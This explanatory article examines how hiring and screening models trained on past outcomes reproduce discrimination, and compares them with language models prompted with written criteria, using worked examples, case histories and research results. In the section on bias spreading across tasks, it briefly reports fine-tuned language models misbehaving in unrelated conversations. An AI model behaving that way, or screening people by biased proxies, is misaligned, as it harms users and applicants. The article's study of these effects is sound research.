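# Bias from Historical Outcome Data in Trained Models, and the Alternative of Criteria Given at Query Time

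## Two ways of setting the standard a model applies

Employers, hospitals, police forces and welfare agencies use statistical models to choose people or cases for closer attention, such as applicants to interview, patients to enrol in a care programme, or benefit claims to investigate. Each model applies a standard for what counts as a good applicant or a suspicious claim. An organisation can let the model learn that standard from records of past decisions and their results, or it can write the standard down and give it to a general-purpose language model with each case. A model that learns from past decisions can repeat any discrimination they contain. Written criteria avoid this source of bias, but bias can still enter through the criteria themselves, the language model's own training, and any documents that accompany the request.

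### One pile of applications, screened twice

Suppose an employer has 10,000 applications for 100 posts. Its recruiters can read 1,000 résumés properly, and it wants software to choose which 1,000. *Key findings*, a 2026 account of automated hiring from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a graduate and apprentice scheme of about this size.

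The company has ten years of files. For each past applicant it holds a résumé and some outcome records, meaning stored facts about what happened to the person: an interview, a hire, a manager's rating two years later. A data scientist picks one of these facts as the label, the outcome the model will learn to predict. Say the label is "hired", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. She turns each résumé into numbers (years of experience, degree subject, the presence of certain words) and attaches an adjustable weight to each number. In one of the simplest models the score is

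score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the numbers from the résumé, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The formula squeezes any total into a score between 0 and 1. At first the weights are arbitrary and the scores are bad guesses. A fitting procedure compares the scores with the labels, nudges the weights in whichever direction shrinks the total error, and repeats this until further nudges stop helping. This is supervised learning: fitting a model to examples with known labels so that it predicts labels for new cases. The product is an outcome-trained model (Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool was one), and it gives a high score to applicants who resemble the people the company used to hire.

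The company could also assess the same pile of applications without training a model itself. It rents access to a language model, a neural network that a developer has already trained on a great deal of text and then taught to follow instructions. For each applicant, the company sends a prompt, the text the model receives with a request, containing the job's requirements, rules for scoring them and one résumé. The model returns a score or a verdict. A model used this way is called a prompted model, and query time is when the company asks it about a particular case. The company may add a search step that finds relevant documents, such as a department's hiring guide or notes on earlier applicants, and pastes them into the prompt. This material is called retrieved context. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes an existing model's weights by continuing its training on further examples.

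### Where the standard sits, and who can change it

In the outcome-trained model, the standard for a good applicant is in the weights, which are fitted to past records rather than written by a person. If the model has only a dozen features, a person can still read the weights and argue about them, but this isn't practical for a neural network with millions of weights. Changing the standard usually means changing the records, the label or the features and refitting the model.

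Often the employer cannot even do that, because a supplier owns the model. For its report *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the ICO audited companies that sell screening and selection software. Most had trained a single model centrally on information from all their client recruiters and deployed it to every client in the same way. An employer that buys such a tool applies a standard based partly on data about other firms' applicants. A few suppliers gave each recruiter a separate version, trained and tested only on that recruiter's candidates.

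Part of a prompted model's standard is readable text. A hiring manager can delete a sentence from it, and the change applies to the next résumé. How much of the standard is readable depends on the prompt. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which tested fourteen language models for racial bias, used a very short one. The prompt begins "You are an HR hiring manager screening a job application", requires a one-word answer, yes or no, and gives the firm, job title, location, posting date and a candidate's profile. It lists no requirements for the job, so a model has to rely on its weights for what makes a good accountant, for example. The standard is therefore hardly more visible than in the outcome-trained design.

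By contrast, Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026), in *AutoScreen-FW*, compiled explicit criteria for Japanese graduate applications, where firms hire on potential and ask open-ended questions. Applicants should begin each answer with its conclusion, support achievements with numbers, and avoid mixing honorific and casual styles. The model scores content, structure and language from 0 to 10, then rates the résumé as high or low quality. Anyone can read these criteria and object to them. For example, honorifics and grammar may matter little in many jobs, and scoring them could disadvantage people who learned Japanese as adults.

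Even carefully written criteria depend partly on the model's weights, because the model must still decide what counts as an "appropriate" episode from someone's student years. The model's developer owns those weights and can replace them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed language-model systems and found that prompts become tied to the behaviour of one model version. An upgrade can break a working system, so some teams keep the old version running. A new model version may therefore change the standard even when an employer leaves the criteria as they were.

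### Mixed designs

Many systems fall between these two. An employer can fine-tune a language model for screening. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier system that sorted résumé content into categories such as education and skills, and used a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model, to score the match with the job. Whether such a system learns to reproduce past hiring decisions depends on the labels in the fine-tuning data. If the labels are past decisions, it is an outcome-trained model, even though it reads prose and regardless of the instructions in the request. If experts scored a set of résumés afresh, it learns their judgement, including any faults.

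Past cases can also enter through the prompt, without any training. *AutoScreen-FW* places a few sample résumés in the prompt beside the criteria, each with an overall verdict or with scores. The model infers the pattern from the examples while its weights stay fixed, a technique known as few-shot in-context learning. Xu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the samples. One groups the résumés by similarity and takes the one nearest the centre of each group. They worried that a model shown only good résumés would anchor on them, so they also tested prompts that included some poor ones. An employer that uses the résumés of people it once hired as samples reintroduces its hiring history at query time. That history is visible in the prompt, though it is harder to see how much it affects each verdict. Another system that Xu and colleagues cite retrieves the recruiters' evaluation criteria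 rather than past cases.

Cost gives employers with large applicant pools a reason to have a trained ranker shorten the list before a prompted language model reviews the remaining applications. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment software, give the example of ConFit v3, in which a trained matching model retrieves 20 candidates and a language model ranks them. They point out that even a perfect second stage cannot recover a qualified person whom the retrieval step missed. In the employer's case, a ranker that discards 9,000 of 10,000 applications does so before the language model applies the written criteria, and an auditor who inspected only the prompt would miss those rejections.

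The order can also be reversed. In some industrial systems, a language model first extracts detailed requirements from job descriptions, and a smaller trained model then uses them to rank people at high volume. One such ranker learned from clicks and conversions. Zhao and Wei warn that behavioural labels like these mix together who was shown to whom, who was interested, and who was qualified.

### How common each design is

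The following surveys cover AI use in HR and recruitment generally and don't separate outcome-trained tools from prompted ones. In December 2025 SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. About 39% of respondents worked in organisations that used AI in HR, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. In Britain, 70% of employers in an Institute of Student Employers survey expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years, according to the ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

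The evidence for training on clients' data is older. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 19 assessment vendors and classed eight as building assessments from the employer's own data. The ICO's auditors, who worked from August 2023 to May 2024, found that almost all the suppliers they visited had trained and tested their tools on candidate information already collected from recruiters. But the audits excluded generative AI, which includes language models, so the auditors were very unlikely to find a prompted screener.

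The best numbers on prompting come from outside hiring. In 14 of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied, the team used an off-the-shelf model without tuning its weights. Developers said they chose prompting because it needs fewer examples than tuning and works better when the model changes. The sample draws disproportionately on the researchers' professional networks, and its systems range from insurance approvals to software maintenance.

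This suggests that trained rankers are well established in recruitment products and that a team building a new system today would probably start with a prompt. Nobody has published reliable figures on how many hiring systems use each approach. Zhao and Wei chose the 40 works in their review to show the range of designs, and they caution against reading their counts as prevalence. They also observe that production systems usually keep older components when they add a language model, so mixed designs may well be the norm.

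### Measuring differences between groups

The simplest measure compares selection rates. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply and the software advances 200 women and 300 men, the rates are 20% and 30%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Many of the suppliers the ICO audited in Britain used the same threshold as a minimum. The ratio doesn't account for sample size. Advancing 2 of 10 women and 3 of 10 men also gives 0.67, but advancing one more woman would close the gap.

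Computing an impact ratio requires only each person's group and the decision, while computing error rates also requires knowing which decisions were correct. Suppose a welfare agency's model flags claims for fraud investigation, and among 1,000 honest claimants in each of two groups it flags 50 in one and 100 in the other. The false positive rates, the shares of honest people whom the model wrongly flags, are 5% and 10%. This gap, called a false positive rate disparity, means that honest people in one group face twice the risk of a needless investigation. In hiring, a positive result favors the applicant, so the error that hurts applicants is the false negative, the rejection of someone who could have done the job. Employers seldom learn about these errors because they never see the rejected person at work.

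In a correspondence study, researchers send employers pairs of applications that match in everything except a signal of group membership, usually the name, and count the replies. Well-known experiments of this type found that employers contacted black applicants less often than otherwise identical white ones. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a 2025 survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, cites these experiments as evidence of direct discrimination. Testers can easily apply the method to software by submitting the same résumé under two names thousands of times and checking whether the score changes.

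A model can pass a test for equal selection rates and fail one for equal treatment of matched candidates, or the other way around. For example, a screener that rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than a year passes the correspondence test, because changing the name on a résumé doesn't change its decision. But if more women than men have taken time out to raise children, it selects women at a lower rate. The employment gap acts as a proxy, a feature that carries information about membership of a protected group.

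The opposite failure is a model that has equal selection rates but fails a name-swap test. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 400 qualified people in group A and 300 in group B. A model that advances 300 qualified people from each group has a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. If it did so by marking down names typical of group A, 100 qualified people were rejected because of their names, and a name swap would reveal this. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, when an employer treats people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, when a uniform procedure produces unequal results. Raghavan and colleagues note that the American Psychological Association's principles for personnel selection expressly reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes, but still treat a group difference as a reason to look harder for bias.

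### Validity, and the meaning of "safer"

A lottery would pass both tests on average, but no employer would want one because it lacks validity, the ability of a selection method to identify people who can do the job. The 1978 guidelines accept three kinds of evidence for validity. A method has criterion validity if its scores correlate with a meaningful result at work, such as sales. It has content validity if it resembles the job itself, as a coding exercise does for a programmer, and construct validity if it measures an underlying trait that the job requires.

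An outcome-trained model appears to have evidence of criterion validity, because its makers can report how well it predicts the label. That evidence is worth little if the label is a poor measure of ability. A model that predicts past hiring decisions perfectly, for example, has shown only that it can imitate the recruiters. A prompted model with sensible criteria has the start of an argument for content validity, but no evidence yet that its scores predict anything. Researchers can test it without job outcomes by building résumés with known differences in qualification, or with none. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that language models do not reliably abstain when two candidates are equally qualified, and that they select demographic groups at different rates, sometimes in favour of historically marginalised ones.

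One design is "safer" than another if it produces smaller unjustified differences between groups (differences that ability to do the job does not explain), keeps adequate validity, and lets people find and correct its errors. The last condition is easy to neglect. Many of the employers who spoke to the ICO had not fully assessed whether their tools were fair. In *Recruitment rewired*, its wider report on the same conversations with more than 30 firms, the regulator concluded that many were probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. These findings come from firms that volunteered to talk, not from a formal audit, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

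Correcting bias also works differently in the two designs. When suppliers in the 2024 audits found bias in a trained tool, they typically removed the data points responsible or gave them less weight, then retested the tool before releasing the new version. The owner of a prompted screener can rewrite a sentence of the prompt in a minute, but needs to do the same testing afterwards, because a model may not follow an instruction that every human reader understands.

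## How training on past decisions copies discrimination

When an employer trains a model on its hiring records, every recorded decision counts as the correct answer. If the recruiters held one group to a higher standard, a model that reproduces that standard will match the records more closely than a model that ignores it. Training therefore favours the discriminatory model, even without any instruction to discriminate.

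### The score that minimises error

Take all past applicants with the same features x, say five years' experience and a degree in accounting. Each has a label Y, which is 1 if recruiters called the person back and 0 if they did not. (Every applicant has a callback label. Performance ratings exist only for people the company hired, which causes a separate problem.) The model receives identical inputs for all these applicants, so it must give them all the same score s. Its average squared error on them is

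E[(Y − s)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − s)²

E[Y | X = x] is the average label among people with features x, which is the share whom recruiters called back. The first term on the right measures how much the labels vary, and it doesn't depend on s. The second term is zero when s equals the callback rate and positive otherwise, so the callback rate gives the lowest average error. Data scientists usually fit logistic models with log loss instead, but the callback rate minimizes its average too. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores approach E[Y | X] for every combination of features.

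Now suppose the recruiters called back members of group A who cleared one bar and members of group B who cleared a higher one. Write m_A(x) and m_B(x) for the two groups' callback rates among people with features x, and d(x) = m_A(x) − m_B(x) for the penalty that the higher bar imposes. A model that has group membership among its inputs learns both rates and scores B applicants lower by d(x). If the company deletes group membership, the best score becomes a mixture of the two rates:

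E[Y | X = x] = m_A(x) − P(B | X = x) · d(x)

P(B | X = x) is the share of group B among people with features x. Deleting the attribute leaves the penalty in the formula but applies it to applicants from both groups, who now lose points in proportion to this share. The two groups would lose the same amount on average only if the remaining features carried no information about group membership, and résumés contain a lot of such information.

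Calling d(x) a penalty assumes that A and B applicants with the same features are equally able on average. If they are not, part of the gap reflects a real difference in ability, and we cannot tell from the callback records how large that part is.

### A group-blind model with one proxy

Suppose 500 qualified people from each of two groups, A and B, applied in the past. Recruiters called back 300 from group A (60%) and 200 from group B (40%). The company removes group membership from the data before training. One remaining feature, such as living in a particular postcode or belonging to a particular club, is irrelevant to the job and recruiters ignored it, but 10% of A and 80% of B have it.

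| | Group A | Group B | Callbacks | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the proxy | 50 | 400 | 30 + 160 = 190 of 450 | 42% |
| Without the proxy | 450 | 100 | 270 + 40 = 310 of 550 | 56% |

The average score is about 55% for group A and 45% for group B. This gap of 10 points is half the recruiters' gap of 20, and a company that compared only average scores might take this for progress.

But the employer has to use the scores to decide whom to interview. If it sets the cut-off at 50%, it selects everyone without the proxy and nobody with it. It therefore interviews 450 of the 500 qualified people in group A (90%) and 100 of the 500 in group B (20%). The impact ratio falls from 0.67 under the recruiters to 0.22. The recruiters were biased but inconsistent, so they still selected 200 people from group B, whereas the cut-off applies their bias to everyone with the proxy.

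How much a cut-off enlarges the gap depends on where it is set. In this example, a cut-off of 40% would select everybody and one of 60% would select nobody. Real models use many features, so their scores are more spread out and selection rates change more gradually as the cut-off moves. If the employer chose interviewees by lottery, using each person's score as their chance of selection, the selection rates would be 55% for A and 45% for B. Deleting group membership did reduce the gap. A model with that input would score A at 60% and B at 40%, so the original cut-off would select all of A and none of B. But the blind model's decisions are still far more unequal than the recruiters' were.

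Testing the model on records held back from training would not expose the problem, because the same recruiters produced those labels. A model that gave all 1,000 qualified people a score of 50% would have a mean squared error of 0.250. The error is 0.245 for the group-blind model with the proxy and 0.240 for a model that uses group membership directly. A data scientist who picks the model with the lowest error will therefore pick the most discriminatory of the three. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues that, when labels are biased, a feature that improves prediction of the recorded label can worsen prediction of the outcome that matters.

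### Planted bias in synthetic résumés

A company could find and delete a single irrelevant feature, but in prose hundreds of words each carry a little information about gender. In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) tested what happens with text, using a dataset whose makers had added a known bias. It holds 24,000 synthetic profiles, each with a short biography and seven features such as education and previous experience. One set of scores depends only on the candidate's competencies and labour sector, with weights chosen by human-resources experts, while a second set lowers women's scores.

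The researchers passed each biography through BERT or RoBERTa, two early language models that turn text into lists of numbers. They left those models unchanged and trained a small network to predict the score from the numbers. Gender was not an input, although the biographies contained names and gendered words.

Women made up 51% of the BERT-based system's top 500 candidates when it was trained on the fair scores, and 31% when it was trained on the biased scores. With the RoBERTa-based system, their share fell from 52% to 33%. Peña and colleagues also counted how many of the women who deserved a place, judged by the fair scores, got one. That share fell from 80% to 55% with BERT and from 77% to 56% with RoBERTa, while the share for men rose by about ten points. The employer would lose too, because the shortlists included 71% of all deserving candidates instead of 78% with BERT, and 70% instead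 of 75% with RoBERTa.

The team then looked for the words that most affected the biased scores. In women's biographies these included "children", "family" and, in one case, "husband". In the education sector the women's list also had "psychology" and "health", where the men's had "engineering" and "economics". An employer could ignore "husband" without losing relevant information, but a degree in psychology can be relevant to a job, so "psychology" may be both a proxy for gender and a qualification. The researchers also plotted the BERT-based network's internal representations of the candidates. When the network was trained on biased scores, the representations clustered mainly by gender. Nobody had trained it to recognise gender, but gender helped it predict the labels. When the network was trained fairly, the representations clustered by labour sector.

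Artificial penalties are probably more regular than the prejudices of a real recruiting department, so these percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real firm. The experiment does establish the causal link, because only the labels differed between the fair and biased runs.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

Decades before anyone could fine-tune a language model, a London medical school built software to copy its selectors' decisions. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's and an admissions assessor, wanted to save time on the first reading of applications, which eliminated about three-quarters of the candidates. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened students, then wrote a program to do the same. He also hoped the program would make the process more consistent.

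*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, described the program shortly after an official inquiry condemned it. Franglen modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record.

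Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in November 1986. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls walking past an office where an administrator was processing applications. He asked the man to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When the man entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version of the applicant would get an interview and the second would be rejected. Collier published this account 34 years later, but other evidence supports his memory. IEEE Spectrum reports that the inquiry found a penalty of up to 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman. Together these make 18 points, the same difference Collier remembers.

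He and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven, according to Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988). Lowry and Macpherson wrote that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

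Histories of artificial intelligence now include the case, but Franglen wrote the program's rules himself rather than having the program learn them automatically. When an internal review questioned the use of names and birthplaces, he answered that these rules came from data on earlier admissions. He had adjusted a scoring rule by hand until it matched past decisions, which is roughly what a fitting procedure does.

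Lowry and Macpherson also held that the program only reflected existing bias and introduced no new bias. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. Sixty applicants are 3% of 2,000, so a program could agree with the panel about 95% of applicants and still treat those 60 more harshly than the panel would have. Later accounts also misreport the correlation as the program and panel agreeing 90–95% of the time, which is a different statistic.

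The software made the discrimination easy to prove. Collier changed two entries and read the penalty off a screen, which he could not have done with a human selector. St George's was probably not the worst offender. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, where nobody could inspect the selectors' reasoning in this way.

### Amazon's résumé ranker

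Most of what is publicly known about Amazon's experiment comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that relies on five anonymous people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team built software to score applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

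By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which few people would think to check as proxies for gender. Amazon edited the programs to neutralise the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways.

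Popular versions of the story add details that Dastin did not report. According to his 2018 Reuters article, Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, and the article mentions no audits. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), a study of gender bias in language models, gives 2018 as the end of the project and internal audits that revealed the bias as the cause. Gender bias wasn't the only reason for stopping, since the models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results "almost at random". It is unclear whether the tool kept any woman from getting a job. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations.

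More importantly, Dastin does not report which outcome the models predicted, and the usual explanation, that most of the résumés came from men, is incomplete. E[Y | X] depends on the rate at which the company hired women, not on how many applied. If recruiters had hired equally qualified men and women at equal rates, the word "women's" would have carried no information about hiring, however rare it was. The recruiters may have favoured men. The data may also have contained too few women for stable estimates, which would fit the near-random results, or the models may have scored applicants by their resemblance to the existing workforce. Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union gives this last explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, arguing that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce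 the workforce's demographics. Her argument is sound for a tool of that design, but Dastin's article does not establish that Amazon's tool worked that way.

### Bias from fine-tuning data and from pretraining

A company that fine-tunes a language model starts from the developer's pretrained weights, which already encode associations such as the one between nursing and women. If the finished screener is biased, the cause could be the company's data or the developer's.

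Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tried to separate the two. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed, using a dataset of more than 400,000 biographies. In a second task, the model judged whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic. Before fine-tuning, the researchers added random noise to the pretrained model's representations of words, ran an algorithm that removes gender associations, or replaced the model with a network that had no pretraining.

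The disparities after fine-tuning barely changed in the occupation task. The classifier recognised surgeons whose biographies had used "he" about 1.3 times as often as those whose biographies had used "she", however strongly the researchers applied the debiasing algorithm. In the toxicity task, noise or a lack of pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias but left the largest biases in place.

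A regression across all the versions linked the bias mainly to the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as the algorithm did for nurses was associated with a rise of only 0.5%. For toxicity, a 10% increase in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning a group was associated with 6.3% more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the pretrained model's negative sentiment towards the group was associated with 3.7% more.

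Pretraining still mattered. When the researchers deleted every mention of terms such as "gay" from the toxicity data, the bias disappeared only in the network without pretraining. The pretrained model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because people often use it as an insult online. Training on equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies for each occupation did not help either. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found the same with BERT. But when they removed the 75 words that the model represented as closest to "he" and "she", the gap in the pretrained model shrank for every occupation. This suggests that much of the disparity came through proxies that remain once the pronouns are gone.

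These experiments are only partly about biased decisions. The labels in the biography task are people's actual occupations, so the data reflect unequal numbers of men and women in those occupations rather than unfair judgements. If few surgeons in the data are women, feminine wording lowers the predicted probability of "surgeon", and the error-minimising model will miss a larger share of female surgeons than of male ones, even though every label is correct. Because the label is the occupation itself, these numbers affect predictions in a way that they would not for a model predicting who gets hired.

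### Larger language models

Size alone is unlikely to protect a model against biased labels, because a larger model can fit E[Y | X] more closely, including the recruiters' penalty. BERT has about 110 million weights, while Gaebler and colleagues studied a related kind of training in models with 12 to 20 billion. They tested reward models, which learn from people's choices between alternative answers and then score new answers, often to guide the training of a language model. When the preference labels contained a gender bias, standard reward models largely replicated it. A reward built from separately scored written criteria passed on much less of the bias to the trained model.

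The method of fine-tuning can matter as well as the data. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, a study from the staffing company Randstad, Yadav (2026) audited six models that produce embeddings, the lists of numbers that recommendation systems use to match people with jobs. Knowledge distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's outputs, significantly increased gender bias on a test with occupational biographies. Fine-tuning the same base model to sort examples into two classes produced no detectable change, though there may have been a small one. Distillation uses the other model's outputs as labels, so a company can copy bias from that model just as it can from its recruiters' past decisions.

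Some evidence favours training on past data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared fine-tuning a language model on tables of personal data, including the widely used Adult census dataset, with putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning was significantly fairer in 72.2% of the comparisons. However, one of the fairness measures, average odds difference, compares the groups' error rates using the recorded labels as the truth, so a model that faithfully copied biased labels would score well on it. The result shows that training on outcome records can make errors more even between groups, but not whether the records themselves were fair.

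### Whether the bias spreads to other tasks

An employer that has fine-tuned a general language model on its hiring decisions might later use it to assess promotions or draft references. There is indirect evidence on whether a bias learned from the hiring decisions would also appear in those tasks.

The closest comparison is another experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on answers selected for their political slant. The models' answers also shifted on political topics that the training had left out. The training had little effect on how harmful the answers were. By analogy, a bias learned from hiring decisions could well spread to promotion decisions, a similar task, without making the model worse in every respect.

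Other experiments have produced much broader effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o began to misbehave in unrelated conversations after it was fine-tuned on incorrect advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. Fine-tuning on correct advice had no such effect. But the bad advice was synthetic. With data written by people, broad misbehaviour appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Hiring records are also written by people, and most of the decisions in them are probably reasonable, so they resemble the milder case. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the spread of misbehaviour is predictable from the training data and changes considerably with the data's format. It found no general direction of misalignment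 inside the models that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. The car-maintenance result is therefore weak evidence of what training on a particular company's records would do.

Bias may also spread from one protected group to another within the same task. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) measured how trying to reduce one bias affected others. The other biases sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and religious bias showed the largest changes in both directions. The study suggests that models may not represent racial and religious bias separately. If so, training on decisions that were unfair to women could also change how a model treats religious minorities, and an employer that tested only for gender bias would not notice.

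## How the choice of outcome changes what is learned

An employer might prefer to predict an outcome closer to what it wants than callbacks, such as success in the job, but it knows this only for the people it hired. Selective labels are outcomes known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. Police officers likewise learn whether someone carries a weapon only by searching that person, and banks learn who repays only by lending.

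When a prejudiced manager determines whose performance a company gets to see, a model trained on that performance can favour the group the manager disliked. Selective labels can therefore produce an exception to "bias in, bias out", a common summary of what happens when a company trains a model on the decisions of prejudiced people.

### One manager and three possible labels

Suppose 300 people from group A and 300 from group B apply with identical résumés. Interviews sort each group into equal thirds, with 80%, 60% and 40% chances of succeeding in the job. The company does not enter the interview notes in its database. The manager hires the top two thirds of group A but only the top third of group B. Of the 200 hires from A, 140 succeed (80 from the top third and 60 from the middle third). Of the 100 hires from B, 80 succeed.

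| What the model predicts | Training data | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | People hired | 140 of 200 = 70% | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Being hired | All applicants | 200 of 300 = 67% | 100 of 300 = 33% |
| Being hired and succeeding | All applicants | 140 of 300 = 47% | 80 of 300 = 27% |

The groups are equally able, and a randomly chosen applicant from either has a 60% chance of success. A model that predicts success among hires still scores B higher, because the manager hired only B's strongest candidates. If the manager had applied the same standard to both groups, B's score would have been 70%, the same as A's, so the prejudice added ten points to it.

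A model that predicts hiring reproduces the manager's double standard. A model that predicts "hired and successful" does too, even though its label seems to measure performance, because the label counts every rejected applicant as a failure. That includes the 100 people in B's middle third, 60 of whom would have succeeded.

### Rambachan and Roth's theorems

The example is a special case of a model by Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, who worked it out for police searches and then extended it to hiring. In the hiring version, each applicant has recorded features X, a group R (1 for the disadvantaged group, 0 otherwise) and an eventual outcome Y, which is 1 for success. The manager also sees something the database lacks, U, such as the applicant's performance in an interview. The manager hires anyone for whom

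E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

The left side is the applicant's chance of success given everything the manager knows, c is the ordinary bar, and τ is the extra amount the manager demands from the disadvantaged group. In the example, bars of 60% for A and 70% for B would produce the manager's choices.

Take applicants from the disadvantaged group with the same résumé x. Let m be their average chance of success, and let V be the amount by which the interview moves the manager's estimate above or below m. The manager hires those with V of at least c + τ − m, so the success rate among hires is

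m + E[V | V ≥ c + τ − m]

A larger τ raises the cut-off for V. Raising a cut-off cannot lower the average of the values above it, so the success rate among hires from the group facing prejudice rises or stays the same. The other group's rate doesn't depend on τ. Rambachan and Roth call this theorem bias reversal. The more prejudiced the manager is, the more a model trained on performance among hires favours the group that suffered the prejudice.

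Two further theorems show that models trained on the other labels reproduce the manager's prejudice. A higher bar for the disadvantaged group means that the manager hires fewer of its members, so a model that predicts hiring gives the group lower scores. Fewer of its members are then both hired and successful, so a model that predicts that combination also gives the group lower scores.

The reversal theorem compares a group's score under a more prejudiced manager with its score under a less prejudiced one. It does not guarantee that the group will score above others. If worse schooling had left group B with a lower chance of success at every level, B could still score below A, though by less than it would have under a fair manager. Reversal also does not make the scores accurate. In the example, both groups' scores are too high, by 20 points for B and 10 for A. Reversal also lowers the scores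 of groups that managers have favoured. If the manager had hired everyone from B, B would have scored 60% and A 70%.

Deleting group membership from a model's inputs can change the result unless other features reveal the group perfectly. If they reveal it imperfectly, prejudice against one group may change the scores of people in the other. Suppose nearly everyone in A has some feature that few people in B have, but the B applicants close to the manager's bar are among those few. Raising the bar for B then changes the success rate of hires with that feature, which changes the scores of people who are mostly in A. Rambachan and Roth point out that letting a model use race could therefore reduce its racial discrimination in some cases.

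The researchers tested the theorems on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. Police who are prejudiced against a group search its members on weaker suspicion, so a smaller share of those searches find contraband. The researchers kept only stops that had led to a search and used half of them to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband. In the other half, they treated people as unsearched if their estimated chance fell below a threshold, which they varied by race to imitate different degrees of prejudice. They then trained new models without the officer's stated reason for the stop, which stood in for U.

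As the simulated police became more biased, a model trained to predict whether searched people carried contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models trained to predict the decision to search, or the combined outcome "searched and carrying contraband", placed more of them there. The simulation shows that the pattern holds in real, finite data. But the researchers built the prejudice to match their theory, so the results are not evidence of how real officers behave.

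### What breaks the reversal

The reversal requires success to be measured without bias, and many employers have no such measure. In the example, 80 of the 100 hires from B succeed. If supervisors fail to record one in eight of B's successes, B's recorded rate drops to 70%, the same as A's. If they miss more, B falls below A. This is the label bias described in the previous section, except that it affects performance ratings instead of hiring decisions. Rambachan and Roth rule it out by assuming that the outcome is measured without bias. In their policing example, the assumption would fail if officers planted evidence on black suspects or ignored it on white ones.

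Accurate ratings can mislead too. A manager who holds group B to a higher bar may also give its members less training or poorer sales territories. If this lowers their chance of success by 15 percentage points, B's success rate among hires falls from 80% to 65%, below A's. The ratings would match the sales figures, but the model would underestimate how well B's members would perform under equal treatment.

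Small samples can also hide a real advantage. Suppose the company had hired only ten people from B, each with an 80% chance of success. Six or fewer would succeed 12% of the time, putting B's record below A's 70%. Many fitting procedures also shrink weights towards zero when there is little evidence for them, so the advantage might not affect the model's predictions. If a manager is prejudiced enough to hire nobody from B, there is no performance data about B.

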